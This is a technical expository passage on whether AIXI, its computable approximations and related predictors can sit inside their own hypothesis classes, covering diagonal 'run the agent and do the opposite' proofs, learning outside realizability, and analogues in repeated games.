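With ε = 0.01, ν has about 99 per cent of the weight and ξ about 1 per cent while the agent follows π. Departing from π has a value of 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its expected value is at most 0.0099. Following π has an expected value of more than 0.01, so AIXI keeps following it.

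We can use this to put an AIXI inside its own hypothesis class. Let π be the policy that always takes α, and consider a world that pays a reward of 1/2 at every step, whatever the agent does. As an agent follows π in this world, the value ξ gives π is positive at every step and converges to 1/2, so it stays above some positive number. If we build ξ′ with an ε smaller than that number, the AIXI defined by ξ′ takes α at every step in this world. A one-line program can reproduce its actions, so a world that shows a copy of this AIXI in this position is in the AIXI's own class.

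AIXI's hypothesis class therefore excludes only some of the worlds in which an AIXI exists. For every universal machine, the class excludes any world that displays the actions of an unrewarded AIXI. It also excludes any world in which the agent can set a second AIXI's rewards and watch what that AIXI does, since the agent could choose to give it no reward. A hypothesis that correctly describes AIXI's behaviour in every situation would have to describe what it does without reward, so the class cannot contain that hypothesis.

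Dogmatic priors cannot prevent this. If every reward is 0, the value ξ gives to π falls towards zero and eventually drops below ε, at which point Theorem 7 no longer applies. Leike and Hutter explain that an agent with such poor prospects has little to lose by breaking the rule. A smaller ε can only postpone the break.

If the agent's lifetime is fixed and finite, the hypothesis class no longer has to exclude worlds that contain AIXI, because a finite table can hold all the actions that matter. The prior can also make AIXI's behaviour arbitrary in this case. Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine that first reads one random bit for each step of the agent's life, then uses each bit to decide whether to swap the agent's two actions at that step. In the resulting mixture, the agent's actions don't affect the probability of any percept within its lifetime, so every policy is optimal.

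### A program can contain its own source code

AIXI's hypothesis class contains only computable environments. AIXI is uncomputable, so a world that contains it is uncomputable too and falls outside the class. This reason is separate from the problem of size, which *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, describes for agents in the physical world. A world that contains an agent is larger than the agent, and to model that world in every detail, the agent would need a model of itself as big as the whole agent.

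For programs, describing oneself is not difficult. The trick is called quining, and it also works in English:

> Write out the following text, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write out the following text, then write it again in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes the whole instruction. A program can likewise write out its own code by using a block of data that describes the rest of that code, and it can then use the copy in further calculations. *Embedded Agency* uses quining in a small example where an agent's code and its universe's code refer to each other. The survey also grants that an agent smaller than its world might know that world's exact laws and starting conditions but be able to work out the consequences only roughly.

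A computable world cannot contain a machine that carries out AIXI's definition in every situation, though it can contain a book that includes the definition, since the definition is only a few lines long.

Programs cannot, in general, predict their own choices. Suppose a program Q could read the source code of any program that chooses between α and β and correctly report its choice. We could then write a program that reconstructs its own source code, runs Q on it and takes the action Q didn't report. Q would have to be wrong about this program or never finish. If the program runs a copy of itself instead of Q, the copy must first run another copy, and so on, so none of them ever reaches a decision.

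The survey describes a problem for an ideal Bayesian agent, which is supposed to give probability 1 to every logical truth. If such an agent knows its own source code, it should already know what it will do. AIXI avoids this problem because its hypotheses take its actions as inputs and do not predict them.

### Stronger worlds need a stronger agent

We could try to include AIXI by enlarging the class to every environment that a program with a halting oracle can approximate from below. We can then form a universal mixture over this larger class, as before, and define a new agent that is optimal for that mixture.

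The same proof excludes the new agent. If a program with a halting oracle could print the new agent's unrewarded actions, it could also run an environment that rewards departing from them. The enlarged class would include that environment with positive weight, and the contradiction would follow as before. Randomness does not help either. *Probabilistic Computability and Choice* (2013) notes that the theorem of de Leeuw, Moore, Shannon and Shapiro has a relativised version, which holds when the machines have access to an oracle.

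The enlarged class includes some agents that the original class excluded. A program with a halting oracle can run the limit-computable ε-optimal version of AIXI. Running an exactly optimal AIXI, which is in Δ⁰₃, may take a stronger oracle.

| What the worlds may consult | Agents these worlds can run | Agent the class excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Computable agents | AIXI |
| A halting oracle | Also a nearly optimal AIXI | The optimal agent for this class |
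| An oracle for which programs print forever | Also an exactly optimal AIXI | The optimal agent for this class |

The table could go on indefinitely. *Embedded Agency* describes the same pattern for oracle machines in general, where each type can answer questions about the types below it but not all questions about its own type.

Combining all the levels does not help. Programs with oracles from any finite level of the arithmetical hierarchy can run only countably many worlds, so we can give each world a positive weight and define an optimal agent for the mixture. If the agent's unrewarded actions were computable at some level, the environment that rewards departing from them would also be at that level, which leads to the same contradiction.

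Computability therefore plays a smaller part in the proof than it seems to. The proof needs a prior that gives every world in the class positive weight, and an agent that is exactly optimal for that prior. It also needs a class in which any world that can generate a sequence of actions has a counterpart that rewards the agent for departing from that sequence. Computable worlds satisfy this condition because a program that can print a sequence can also compare it with the agent's actions. Reflective oracles avoid the contradiction by randomising, so that a world can run the agent without being able to determine in advance which action the agent will take.

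## What happens to learning when the truth lies outside the hypothesis class?

Most proofs that AIXI or Solomonoff's predictor learns assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is in the hypothesis class. These proofs do not cover a world that displays the actions of an unrewarded AIXI, because that world is outside the class. One guarantee about prediction holds on every possible sequence, but an agent with that guarantee can still choose bad actions forever.

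### What realizability buys

Solomonoff's 1978 bound on prediction error follows from dominance in a few lines. Suppose a computable measure μ generates a sequence of bits, and let dₜ be the difference between the probabilities that μ and Solomonoff's prior M give to a 0 at step t. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, 2dₜ² is at most the expected value of the logarithm of a ratio, namely μ's probability for the next bit divided by M's. Adding these logarithms over all steps gives the logarithm of a single ratio for the whole string, and dominance keeps that ratio below 1/w(μ):

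$$2\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\,d_t^{2}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\,\ln\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{M(x_{1:n})}\;\le\;\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$$

With a weight of 2^(−k), the expected total of dₜ² is at most k ln √2. (Leike and Hutter quote the same constant for the errors on both symbols together, but this argument gives twice that.) If μ takes 100 bits to describe, the total is at most about 35, so on average M's probability is off by more than 0.1 at fewer than 3,500 steps. We can't tell from the bound when those steps occur.

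If the sequence is deterministic, the plain errors also have a finite total. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) bounds this total by k ln 2 plus a constant, where the error at each step is one minus the probability M gives to the correct bit. For k = 100 bits, the first term is about 69. Leike and Hutter also cite a bound on wrong guesses: if a predictor that knows μ makes E of them, one based on M makes at most E plus some multiple of √E.

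These bounds concern the next symbol, but an agent that plans needs to be right about the distant future too. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the theorem that covers this, known as merging of opinions, in 1962. It assumes that the learner's distribution ξ gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under μ. Then, with μ-probability one,

$$\sup_{A}\,\bigl|\,\xi(A\mid x_{<t})-\mu(A\mid x_{<t})\,\bigr|\;\to\;0$$

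where A ranges over all events, including events about the entire infinite future. Sterkenburg uses the theorem to show that a Bayesian mixture converges to any measure in its class, since dominance implies Blackwell and Dubins's condition.

Predictions of the next symbol can converge without any such merging. Suppose a coin always lands heads, and a forecaster gives tails a probability of 1/(t+1) at step t. By step 1,000 the forecaster's error is below 0.001, but the forecaster still gives only an even chance of seeing no tails in the next thousand flips, and no chance of never seeing tails again. This violates the condition because the sequence of all heads is certain to occur but has probability zero in the forecasts.

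Leike uses merging to derive on-policy value convergence, the theorem behind the proof that AIXI is not computable. The derivation requires merging because a policy's value depends on rewards far in the future.

### The guarantee that holds on every sequence

Dominance is an inequality between two functions, so it holds on every string, whatever produced the string. The bound on M's total logarithmic loss (log-loss), which came up in the reply to Putnam, therefore needs no assumption about the source of the data. For any rival ν in the class and any data x,

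$$L_M(x)-L_\nu(x)\;=\;\log_2\frac{\nu(x)}{M(x)}\;\le\;\log_2\frac{1}{w(\nu)}$$

No hypothesis in M's class is true of a world that shows the actions of an unrewarded AIXI. If AIXI takes α nine times out of ten, for example, a 100-bit program that always gives α a probability of 0.9 loses about 0.47 bits per step, or 469,000 bits in a million steps. M gives that program a weight of 2^(−100), so over those million steps M loses at most 100 bits more than the program does, an average of at most one ten-thousandth of a bit per step.

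A rival predictor that stored the whole action sequence would have no loss. No program can print the sequence, so M's excess loss over this rival grows without limit. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) explain such gaps by the information about the data that the rival's code already contains. They prove that M's excess loss is at most a constant plus the mutual information between the rival's code and the data, which measures how much the code helps to describe the data. If a rival consists of a 100-bit method and a million random bits unrelated to the data, the bound based on its length is about 1,000,100 bits, while the mutual information bound stays near 100 bits or below. The mutual information bound holds even if an adversary chooses the data.

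*Embedded World-Models*, part of Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute), concludes that AIXI need not assume that the world is computable, only that all rival predictors are. This is a fair reading of the bound, but the bound concerns total log-loss, and a small excess in that total doesn't imply that the predictions converge.

As Sterkenburg notes, a mixture may fail to converge on a sequence even when one of its members does. Suppose a member loses 1/t bits at step t, so that its probability for the correct bit approaches one. Its total loss grows without limit, by about 0.69 bits each time t doubles. Another predictor could have a smaller total loss without converging, if it lost half a bit at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and nothing in between. At each of those steps, it would give the correct bit a probability of only 0.71.

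The bound also depends on giving each rival a positive weight, which is possible only for a countable class. *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (2016) describes a set of predictors for which every Bayesian mixture can fall behind the best member by a fixed amount per step, while some other predictor never falls behind in this way. This result limits Bayesian methods in general, but not AIXI, because its class is countable.

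### Why good predictions need not lead to good choices

According to MIRI, even when a learner's log-loss is bounded, its posterior may swing between hypotheses forever, its probabilities may be badly calibrated, and its estimates of averages, hidden variables and causes may be wrong.

In a standard example, a learner watches repeated tosses of a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 1/3 and that it is 2/3. It starts out thinking them equally likely. Each head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3, and each tail halves them. The odds follow a random walk, so the learner switches infinitely often between being 99.9 per cent sure of one hypothesis and being 99.9 per cent sure of the other.

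Suppose the learner can bet on heads, bet on tails or decline before each toss. A correct bet pays 1, a wrong bet pays 0 and declining pays 0.55. Declining is always best, since either bet pays only 0.5 on average. But as soon as the odds are two to one for either hypothesis, the learner expects its preferred bet to win with probability 5/9, or about 0.556, so it bets. The odds are even at a shrinking fraction of the steps, so the learner bets almost all the time and loses an average of 0.05 per toss compared with declining. Its log-loss still stays within one bit of the better hypothesis's. More exploration would not help, because the learner sees every toss whether or not it bets.

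AIXI's class contains the fair coin, so AIXI would not make this mistake. The example applies to worlds missing from the class.

Actions an agent does not take pose a further problem, because they produce no percepts and so no log-loss. Suppose an agent always takes α, which gives a reward of 0.5. One hypothesis with weight 2^(−30) gives β a reward of 0.1, and another with weight 2^(−40) gives it 0.9. Both predict every percept from α perfectly, so their relative weights stay at 1,024 to one forever. If the less likely hypothesis is true, the agent gets 0.4 less reward at every step than it would by taking β.

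This can happen even when the truth is in the class. Realizability makes a remedy possible, because an agent that explores enough will gather evidence for a hypothesis that is right about every action. MIRI mentions one such result for a variant of AIXI that uses Thompson sampling, which means the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to the hypotheses' current weights and acts on it for a while. If the true environment is outside the class, the class may contain no correct hypothesis for the evidence to support. We don't know whether AIXI performs well without realizability, since the existing optimality results for its actions all assume realizability in some form.

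### An agent that predicts its own actions

Joint AIXI, the variant from Wyeth and Hutter that has to explain its own actions as well as its percepts, uses one universal distribution, namely Solomonoff's prior M applied to the complete record of actions and percepts, a₁e₁a₂e₂… To predict the result of an action, it conditions on that action as it would on any other data:

$$M(e_t\mid a_1e_1\ldots a_t)\;=\;\frac{M(a_1e_1\ldots a_te_t)}{M(a_1e_1\ldots a_t)}$$

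The product of these conditional probabilities over all steps defines an environment, and joint AIXI is the optimal policy for it.

In joint AIXI, a hypothesis gains weight by predicting the agent's actions as well as its percepts, whereas in AIXI only percepts count. Suppose two hypotheses agree on every percept so far, but one gave each of the agent's actions a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.5. After ten steps, the weight of the first relative to the second has grown by a factor of 357, and the two may disagree about what the next action will bring. Wyeth and Hutter compare this to evidential decision theory, in which an agent judges an action partly by what choosing it reveals about the world.

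Joint AIXI picks its actions by their expected reward rather than drawing them from M. Because Wyeth and Hutter found it hard to guarantee anything useful about such actions, they let an adversary choose the actions and ask whether the agent still learns how the percepts depend on them.

The test environment has two actions, 0 and 1, and returns the latest action as the reward. AIXI learns this simple rule quickly, but joint AIXI can fail to learn it.

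### How a universal predictor misses a copied bit

In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) prove that M can fail to learn a computable pattern in some of the bits when the other bits are arbitrary. In their example, each even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it. For some choice of the odd-numbered bits, M's probability for the correct even-numbered bit does not converge to one.

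The proof exploits the possibility that a program stops printing. It first constructs a string z after which M is almost certain that nothing more will come:

1. Fix a number n and start with the empty string. Whenever M gives more than 2^(−n) to the current string followed by some bit, append the opposite bit.
2. Each addition gives up more than 2^(−n) of M's probability, so there are fewer than 2^n additions. When they end, z followed by 0 and z followed by 1 have a probability of at most 2^(−n) each.
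3. M gives z itself much more than that, because a program can carry out this procedure from n alone, and describing n takes only about 2 log₂ n bits.

For n = 30, ignoring constants, z has probability at least 2^(−10), and its two continuations have a combined probability of at most 2^(−29). M therefore assigns a probability of less than 1 in 500,000 to the sequence continuing. Lattimore and colleagues then join strings of this kind, with n growing fast enough, into one infinite sequence on which M infinitely often wrongly predicts that the sequence will end.

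Finally, Lattimore and colleagues double every bit of the original sequence. For each program that prints the original sequence and stops after some bit, another program prints the doubled sequence and stops just before that bit's copy. M therefore keeps assigning non-negligible probability to the sequence ending where a copy is due. It does not come to predict the wrong bit, and they remark that its probability for the correct bit always stays above some positive constant.

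If the odd bits are actions and the even bits are percepts, this result is Theorem 6 of Wyeth and Hutter. Theorem 7 is the consequence for joint AIXI. If joint AIXI's probability for the correct percept falls to 0.9 or lower infinitely often, the probability it gives to all the percepts together tends to zero, since it is at most 0.9 after the first such fall, 0.81 after the second, and so on. AIXI's mixture ξ always gives those percepts a probability of at least the copying environment's weight, so joint AIXI's predictions do not dominate ξ (Theorem 8). Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that ξ does not dominate joint AIXI's predictions either.

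It remains a little uncertain how general the failure is. Lattimore and colleagues state that their results hold for every universal machine. Bauwens and Kuznetsov define M more broadly, as any lower semicomputable semimeasure that dominates all the others, and think the failure occurs for some of these but not all.

AIXI's own mixture avoids this failure because it treats actions as inputs. Adding an action to the record doesn't change the record's probability, so only percepts reduce it. If a k-bit program computes each percept from the latest action, the product of AIXI's probabilities for the correct percepts never falls below about 2^(−k). Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that the total error is therefore at most k ln 2 plus a constant, even if an adversary chooses the actions.

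### What normalisation repairs

M fails because it assigns too much probability to the sequence ending. The normalised prior rules out an ending, and Lattimore and colleagues prove that its predictions converge on any computable pattern in the sequence, however irregular the rest is.

Some programs follow the pattern for a while and then print a wrong bit. We can recognise the first mistake by computing the pattern, so we can cut each program's output off there. The shortened programs are self-delimiting, meaning that none is the beginning of another with a different output. Their total weight is at most about 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program that prints the string up to and including the mistake and then halts. Replacing the wrong bit with the correct one changes K by at most a constant. On every infinite sequence, the ratio of the probability M gives a beginning to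 that beginning's 2^(−K) grows without bound as the beginning gets longer. The weight of the wrong bit therefore becomes negligible compared with that of the correct one.

For joint AIXI, this gives Theorems 10 and 11 of Wyeth and Hutter. With a normalised prior, joint AIXI's predictions converge to the correct percepts in every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, whatever the actions, as long as the interaction never ends. The result for patterns applies because the next percept in every such environment is computable.

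Bauwens and Kuznetsov point out a weakness in the repair, which is that the last fact in the proof rests on a private communication from 2010, and they found no public version. They give their own bound for a pattern with a k-bit program, where the total squared error is at most a constant times k⁴·2^(2k). Even for k = 10, that is about ten billion times the constant. If each predicted bit depends only on the latest input, and the program also meets a fixed time limit, the bound drops to roughly k³ times a power of log k.

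Lattimore and colleagues had asked whether the total plain error is bounded by a multiple of the pattern's complexity. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that it isn't. Consider an environment that always returns 0. For infinitely many lengths N, there is a sequence of N actions on which the normalised prior's total error is at least a constant times

$$\frac{\log N}{(\log\log N)^2}$$

This grows very slowly: with base-2 logarithms, it reaches about 10 when N is 2^1,024. But it has no upper limit. A large total error forces the product of the probabilities for the correct percepts towards zero, so the normalised version of joint AIXI does not dominate AIXI's mixture ξ either. (Neither paper draws this last conclusion, which follows from combining them.)

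Wyeth and Hutter also describe a mixture that keeps joint hypotheses about actions and percepts but updates their weights only on the percepts. It dominates AIXI's ξ, so the copying environment doesn't cause problems for it. The problem in joint AIXI therefore comes from letting the actions change the weights.

### Would the agent ever choose the harmful actions?

Nobody knows what happens to learning when the truth lies outside the hypothesis class. The negative theorems rely on an adversary to supply a sequence of actions that no program can print, but a deployed joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never produce such a sequence.

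There is some reason for optimism in the copying environment. The reward equals the action, so the best policy is to take action 1 every time. If the agent does this, the complete history is computable, and M learns it. An agent that counts missing probability as zero reward also has a reason to avoid actions after which it expects the world to end. Neither is a proof, because an agent that has not yet learned the rule may choose its actions for other reasons.

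The stochastic case is also open. Lattimore and colleagues asked in 2011 whether the normalised prior can learn a pattern that fixes only the probabilities of the selected bits. Wyeth and Hutter consider this unlikely, and the new bounds from Bauwens and Kuznetsov apply to deterministic patterns. The proof of the positive result is little help here because it relies on recognising the first mistake, and a random bit that had a probability of 0.3 is not a mistake.

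### Opponents who are learning too

Game theorists met the same problem earlier. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993), Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer consider players who repeat a game forever. Each player sees every past move, knows their own payoffs, and discounts later ones. Each holds a belief about the others' strategies and plays a best response to it. The belief contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use.

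Under that condition, Blackwell and Dubins's theorem implies that each player's forecasts merge with the actual course of play. Kalai and Lehrer prove that play eventually comes close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy alone. Merging needs only the weaker condition that each player gave positive probability to every event that has positive probability in actual play. As with AIXI, the players learn about the moves they make but may stay wrong about how the others would answer a move that nobody tries. Kalai and Lehrer's result therefore describes the play and leaves open whether the strategies themselves form an equilibrium.

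Some beliefs easily meet the condition. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player thinks the other will cooperate until somebody defects or until some step T, and then defect forever. Each gives every T, including "never", a positive probability. A best response to this belief has the same form, since cooperating gains nothing after the first defection. So each player's actual strategy is among those the other considers.

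This fails with richer beliefs. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose each player gives positive weight to every computable strategy. For any computable strategy σ of the first player, the second has a computable strategy that runs σ and wins every round. The first player would learn to predict that opponent, and a best response would then start to win. Since σ loses every round, it is not a best response, so no computable strategy is. Each player's belief therefore leaves out what a rational opponent does, for the same reason that AIXI's class leaves out AIXI.

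John Nachbar generalised this in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997) and *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2005). He shows that in a large class of two-player repeated games, no beliefs have all three of these properties:

- The players learn to forecast play whenever each uses a strategy that the other considers possible.
- The sets of strategies they consider possible are rich enough, which roughly means that they include simple variations on their members and replies of the kind used against σ.
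- Each player considers some best response of the other possible.

The prisoner's dilemma example avoids the conflict because its players' beliefs are not rich. The players could not learn to predict an opponent who alternates between cooperating and defecting. Nachbar's results show only that, when beliefs are rich, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem cannot explain why play between rational learners would settle down. They don't rule out that it does.

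MIRI distinguishes these games from ordinary machine learning, where the assumption that the truth is in the model class may be wrong but is usually consistent. In a game, this assumption can contradict the assumption that the players choose well. Restoring consistency requires a class that is closed under best responses, such as the class of programs with a reflective oracle.

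## Do computable approximations of AIXI fit inside their own hypothesis classes?

Computable approximations of AIXI usually do not fit inside their own hypothesis classes. AIXI's class contains every computable world, including worlds that run such an approximation. But an approximation can examine only programs within some computational limit, and examining them usually takes more computation than that limit allows.

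### AIXItl and its time limit

Marcus Hutter outlined AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000) and gave the full construction in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007). The t and l stand for limits on time and length.

The obvious design mixes only environments whose programs have at most l bits and take at most t steps. At cycle k, computing this mixture takes time proportional to k · 2^l · t times the number of possible percepts. With l = 20, t = 1,000, two percepts and k = 10, that is about 21 billion steps. Planning ten cycles ahead with two actions takes around 10^15 steps. Hutter rejected this design because he could show only that it does at least as well as agents that plan by brute force within the same limits, and a brute-force chess program given a reasonable amount of time plays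 very badly.

AIXItl searches over policies instead. Each candidate is a program of at most l bits that has t steps per cycle to output an action and a claim, which is a number stating how much reward the program can expect under ξ if it stays in control. AIXItl works as follows:

1. Before the first cycle, it generates every string of a fixed length l_P and checks which ones are valid proofs that some program never overstates its value. It keeps those programs that have at most l bits.
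2. In each cycle, it runs every remaining program for up to t steps. A program that runs out of time gets a claim of 0 and an arbitrary action.
3. It takes the action of the program with the highest claim.

Such proofs exist even though ξ is not computable. A program can approximate its value from below for a fixed number of stages and claim the estimate it has reached, which cannot be too high. (Hutter leaves out the division by the probability of the history. It is the same for every candidate, and it would let the estimates move in both directions.)

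There are about a million programs of 20 bits. With t = 1,000, AIXItl needs on the order of a billion steps per cycle, a million times what it allows each candidate. The proof requirement may eliminate many of these programs. But even if only one remained and used all 1,000 steps, AIXItl would exceed that limit by reading the program's claim and copying its action. The search for proofs adds roughly 10^34 steps for l_P = 100.

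Length is a smaller problem, because AIXItl's code only has to contain the three limits and some fixed instructions. If l and t are both a million and l_P is a billion, the limits take about 70 bits to write down, which leaves plenty of room for the instructions within the million bits that l allows.

The mixture ξ in these claims is the same one AIXI uses, so it gives positive weight to worlds that run AIXItl. A candidate doesn't have time to simulate such a world, but it might use an existing theorem about it. The candidate's claim can also be valid if it leaves that world out, because a claim only has to be a lower bound.

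Hutter's Theorem 14 states that AIXItl is at least as "effectively intelligent" as every candidate, meaning that its claim is at least as high after every history. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a program correctly claims 0.9 in the first cycle and 0 from then on. The later claims are valid too, because 0 never overstates anything. A second program that claims 0.1 then takes over, and the agent may get only 0.1. Hutter lists related limitations:

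- A program may choose good actions but take too long to justify them with a high claim.
- The proof that a program's claims are valid may be longer than l_P, or may not exist.
- A program may be unable to continue a strategy that another program began, as when a new player takes over a game of chess halfway through.

### An agent that considers only context trees

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) built an agent, now known as MC-AIXI-CTW, that could run on test problems. They described it as the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI. Its hypotheses are prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit of a percept from at most the previous D bits. For example, a tree might assign probability 0.3 to a 1 whenever the last two bits were 10.

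There are far too many trees to evaluate one at a time, since their number grows roughly as 2^(2^D). An algorithm called context tree weighting computes the exact mixture in time proportional to D. It keeps counts at every node of a single large tree. At each node above the maximum depth, half the weight goes to trees that stop there and half to trees that look one bit further back. A node that has seen a zeros and b ones gives the next 1 a probability of

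$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}$$

To choose an action, the agent samples many possible futures from the mixture, explores the promising actions more often, and compares their average rewards.

MC-AIXI-CTW is not one of the context trees in its own hypothesis class. Suppose a world displays the actions of a second MC-AIXI-CTW. In one history, action α earned high rewards for the first thousand cycles, and in another, action β did, but both histories end in the same D bits. The second agent may act differently in the two cases because its counts differ. A context tree of depth D with fixed probabilities predicts from only those last D bits, so it must make the same prediction in both.

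The mismatch may do little harm. Veness and colleagues prove that, whatever the actions, the mixture's total expected squared error is at most

$$\min_{\rho}\,\Bigl\{\ln\frac{1}{w(\rho)} + D(\mu\,\|\,\rho)\Bigr\}$$

where ρ ranges over the hypotheses, w(ρ) is the prior weight of ρ, and D(μ‖ρ) measures how far its predictions are from those of the true environment μ. If the second agent settles into a habit that some tree describes well, the first agent will learn to predict it.

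### The speed prior

In 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the speed prior, a computable alternative to Solomonoff's prior M that gives less weight to slow programs. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analysed it and introduced a variant:

$$S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\text{ prints }x}\frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}$$

Here |p| is the length of the program p in bits and t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print x. Doubling a program's running time halves its weight, as does adding one bit to its length. Schmidhuber's original version is, up to a constant factor, the same sum with 2^(−2|p|) in the numerator.

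A program that has run for a long time without producing output can still add its full weight to M. Under a speed prior, the most that a program can add shrinks as it runs, so a calculation can stop once the unfinished programs can add only a negligible amount. Schmidhuber's method works in phases, and phase i runs each program p of at most i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps. Twenty phases take about 40 million steps, after which the unfinished programs can add at most one part in a million to the original prior. For the variant, the bound on what they can add shrinks more slowly, and is 2/(k + 1) after k phases. Reaching the same accuracy therefore takes about two million phases, or more than 2^2,000,000 steps. For a string of length n, this method takes time exponential in n for the original prior and doubly exponential in n for the variant.

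Both priors favour sequences that a program can print in polynomial time. On any such sequence, the number of wrong predictions grows only logarithmically. For random sources of similar difficulty, Filan and colleagues prove that the variant's expected loss is at most a constant multiple of √(n log n) above that of a predictor that knows the source, but they have no comparable result for the original.

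Neither prior is computable in polynomial time. If it were, a polynomial-time program could print the diagonal sequence built against it, but the prior is supposed to make few errors on sequences that such programs print. Filan and colleagues observe that, for this reason, M and the speed priors are all outside the classes they predict.

We can get a stronger bound from the same sequence, though Filan and colleagues do not state it. Let z be the sequence that always takes the symbol less likely under the variant, and let p be a program that prints it. The prior gives the first n bits of z at most 2^(−n), but it must also give them at least p's contribution:

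$$2^{-n}\;\ge\;S_{Kt}(z_{1:n})\;\ge\;\frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,z_{1:n})}$$

So p needs at least 2^(n−|p|) steps to print the first n bits of z. If p has 1,000 bits, the first 1,100 bits of z take at least 2^100 steps. Since p does little except compute the prior, computing the prior must take exponential time on this sequence. A close approximation also takes exponential time, with a base slightly smaller than 2.

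The program p has positive weight in the prior. This causes no contradiction because p's contribution falls by about half with every bit it prints. The predictor can therefore have a hypothesis that describes z perfectly and still do no better than guessing.

On easier sequences, a speed-prior predictor can learn to predict a copy of itself. Filan and colleagues show that approximating the original prior takes only polynomial time along any sequence that a program prints in polynomial time. If printing n symbols takes n² steps, their bound on the prediction time is about n⁶ log n. A world that displays such a sequence together with the copy's guesses is therefore also computable in polynomial time, so it belongs to the class that the prior favours. As with AIXI, the class contains the predictor's behaviour in some situations but not all.

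### How long a predictor has to be

A predictor's length also limits what it can learn, even with unlimited time. Shane Legg proved this in 2006 in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* He counts a sequence as learned if the predictor makes only finitely many errors on it. For any computable predictor, he builds the usual sequence that defeats it, and the program for that sequence is longer than the predictor by only a constant. So a predictor that learns every sequence with a program of at most n bits must itself be at least about n bits long.

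The bound is nearly exact. Legg's matching predictor has a number h built in, the count of programs of at most n bits that print forever. To predict the next symbol, it runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have printed a symbol at that position, then follows one that agrees with the data. Eventually only the h programs that print forever get that far, and those that differ from the data have been ruled out. For n = 1,000, storing h takes about 1,020 bits. No program can compute h for every n, so Legg's proof shows that these predictors exist without giving a way to find them.

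A short predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always predicts 0 learns every sequence that eventually becomes all zeros, however complicated its beginning.

Legg's construction also works against AIXItl if we reward the agent for correct predictions. The resulting program is only slightly longer than AIXItl, so it can easily fit within a length limit l of a million bits. But it has to run AIXItl at every step, which takes longer than t, so no candidate of AIXItl can run it in time.

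For every n, some program learns all sequences of complexity up to n, but when n is large enough, a sound formal system cannot prove this of any particular program. If it could, a short program could search for the proof, extract the predictor and run it. That program would be a much shorter predictor than Legg's theorem allows.

### Running the agent and doing the opposite

The proofs about M, the speed priors and Legg's predictors are all cases of one lemma:

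Suppose that for every agent in some set, a class of environments contains one that runs the agent and gives a reward of 0 for the action the agent chooses and 1 for any other action. Then no agent in the set learns to act well in every environment in the class.

The agent built into the environment always receives a reward of 0, although a reward of 1 is available at every step. For a predictor, the environment prints whichever symbol the predictor assigns a lower probability. The lemma does not depend on the agent's prior, so an agent cannot avoid the problem by giving the hostile environment more weight.

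| Class to be learned | Learners that the lemma rules out | A learner that succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| All computable sequences | Computable ones | M, which is limit computable |
| Sequences printable in polynomial time | Polynomial-time ones | The speed priors, in exponential time or more |
| Sequences with programs of at most n bits | Those shorter than about n bits | Legg's predictor, with slightly more than n bits |
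| Context trees of depth D | None | Context tree weighting, in time proportional to D |

The last row is different because a context tree cannot run context tree weighting. The class therefore contains no environment that runs it and does the opposite of what it predicts, and an algorithm that needs little computation can learn every member. An agent can learn every member of its class and also belong to it only if the class is not closed under running the agent and doing the opposite. This condition is not sufficient, since MC-AIXI-CTW is not a context tree and so is outside its own class.

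A class may also fail to be closed because its limits are too tight for the extra work. Vladimir Vovk described such a class in 1989. A source belongs to it if a program can compute the probability of any string of length n within a fixed polynomial time γ(n), using only a logarithmic number of bits of its code. According to Filan and colleagues, Vovk proved that a polynomial-time predictor can learn every source in the class. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues cite the class in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023) as one that contains its own mixture. This doesn't contradict the lemma, because an opponent has to run the predictor once for every symbol in the string, which can take about n times as long and exceed γ(n). But someone has to choose γ in advance, and the predictor may fail on sources that are only a little slower.

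This escape isn't available for classes with looser limits, such as all polynomial-time programs, because a polynomial-time program that does n times as much work still runs in polynomial time. One remaining option for these classes is to randomise, as reflective oracles do.

### Neural networks and agents that predict themselves

Recent work, such as *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025), extends the comparison with Solomonoff's theory to neural networks. Sterkenburg doubts that we can learn much about these networks from the theory. Any predictor we can run reflects some computable measure of simplicity, so it doesn't inherit the special status claimed for Kolmogorov complexity.

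The lemma applies to a trained language model, as it does to any computable predictor. If the model's weights stay fixed, a program that runs the model and always prints the least likely next word produces a text that the model never learns to predict. This text may be complex, since its program may have to include the whole model. For a network with ten billion parameters of 16 bits each, the program could need 160 billion bits. Legg's theorem therefore doesn't rule out that the model can learn every pattern much simpler than this, although limits on its computing time may rule it out.

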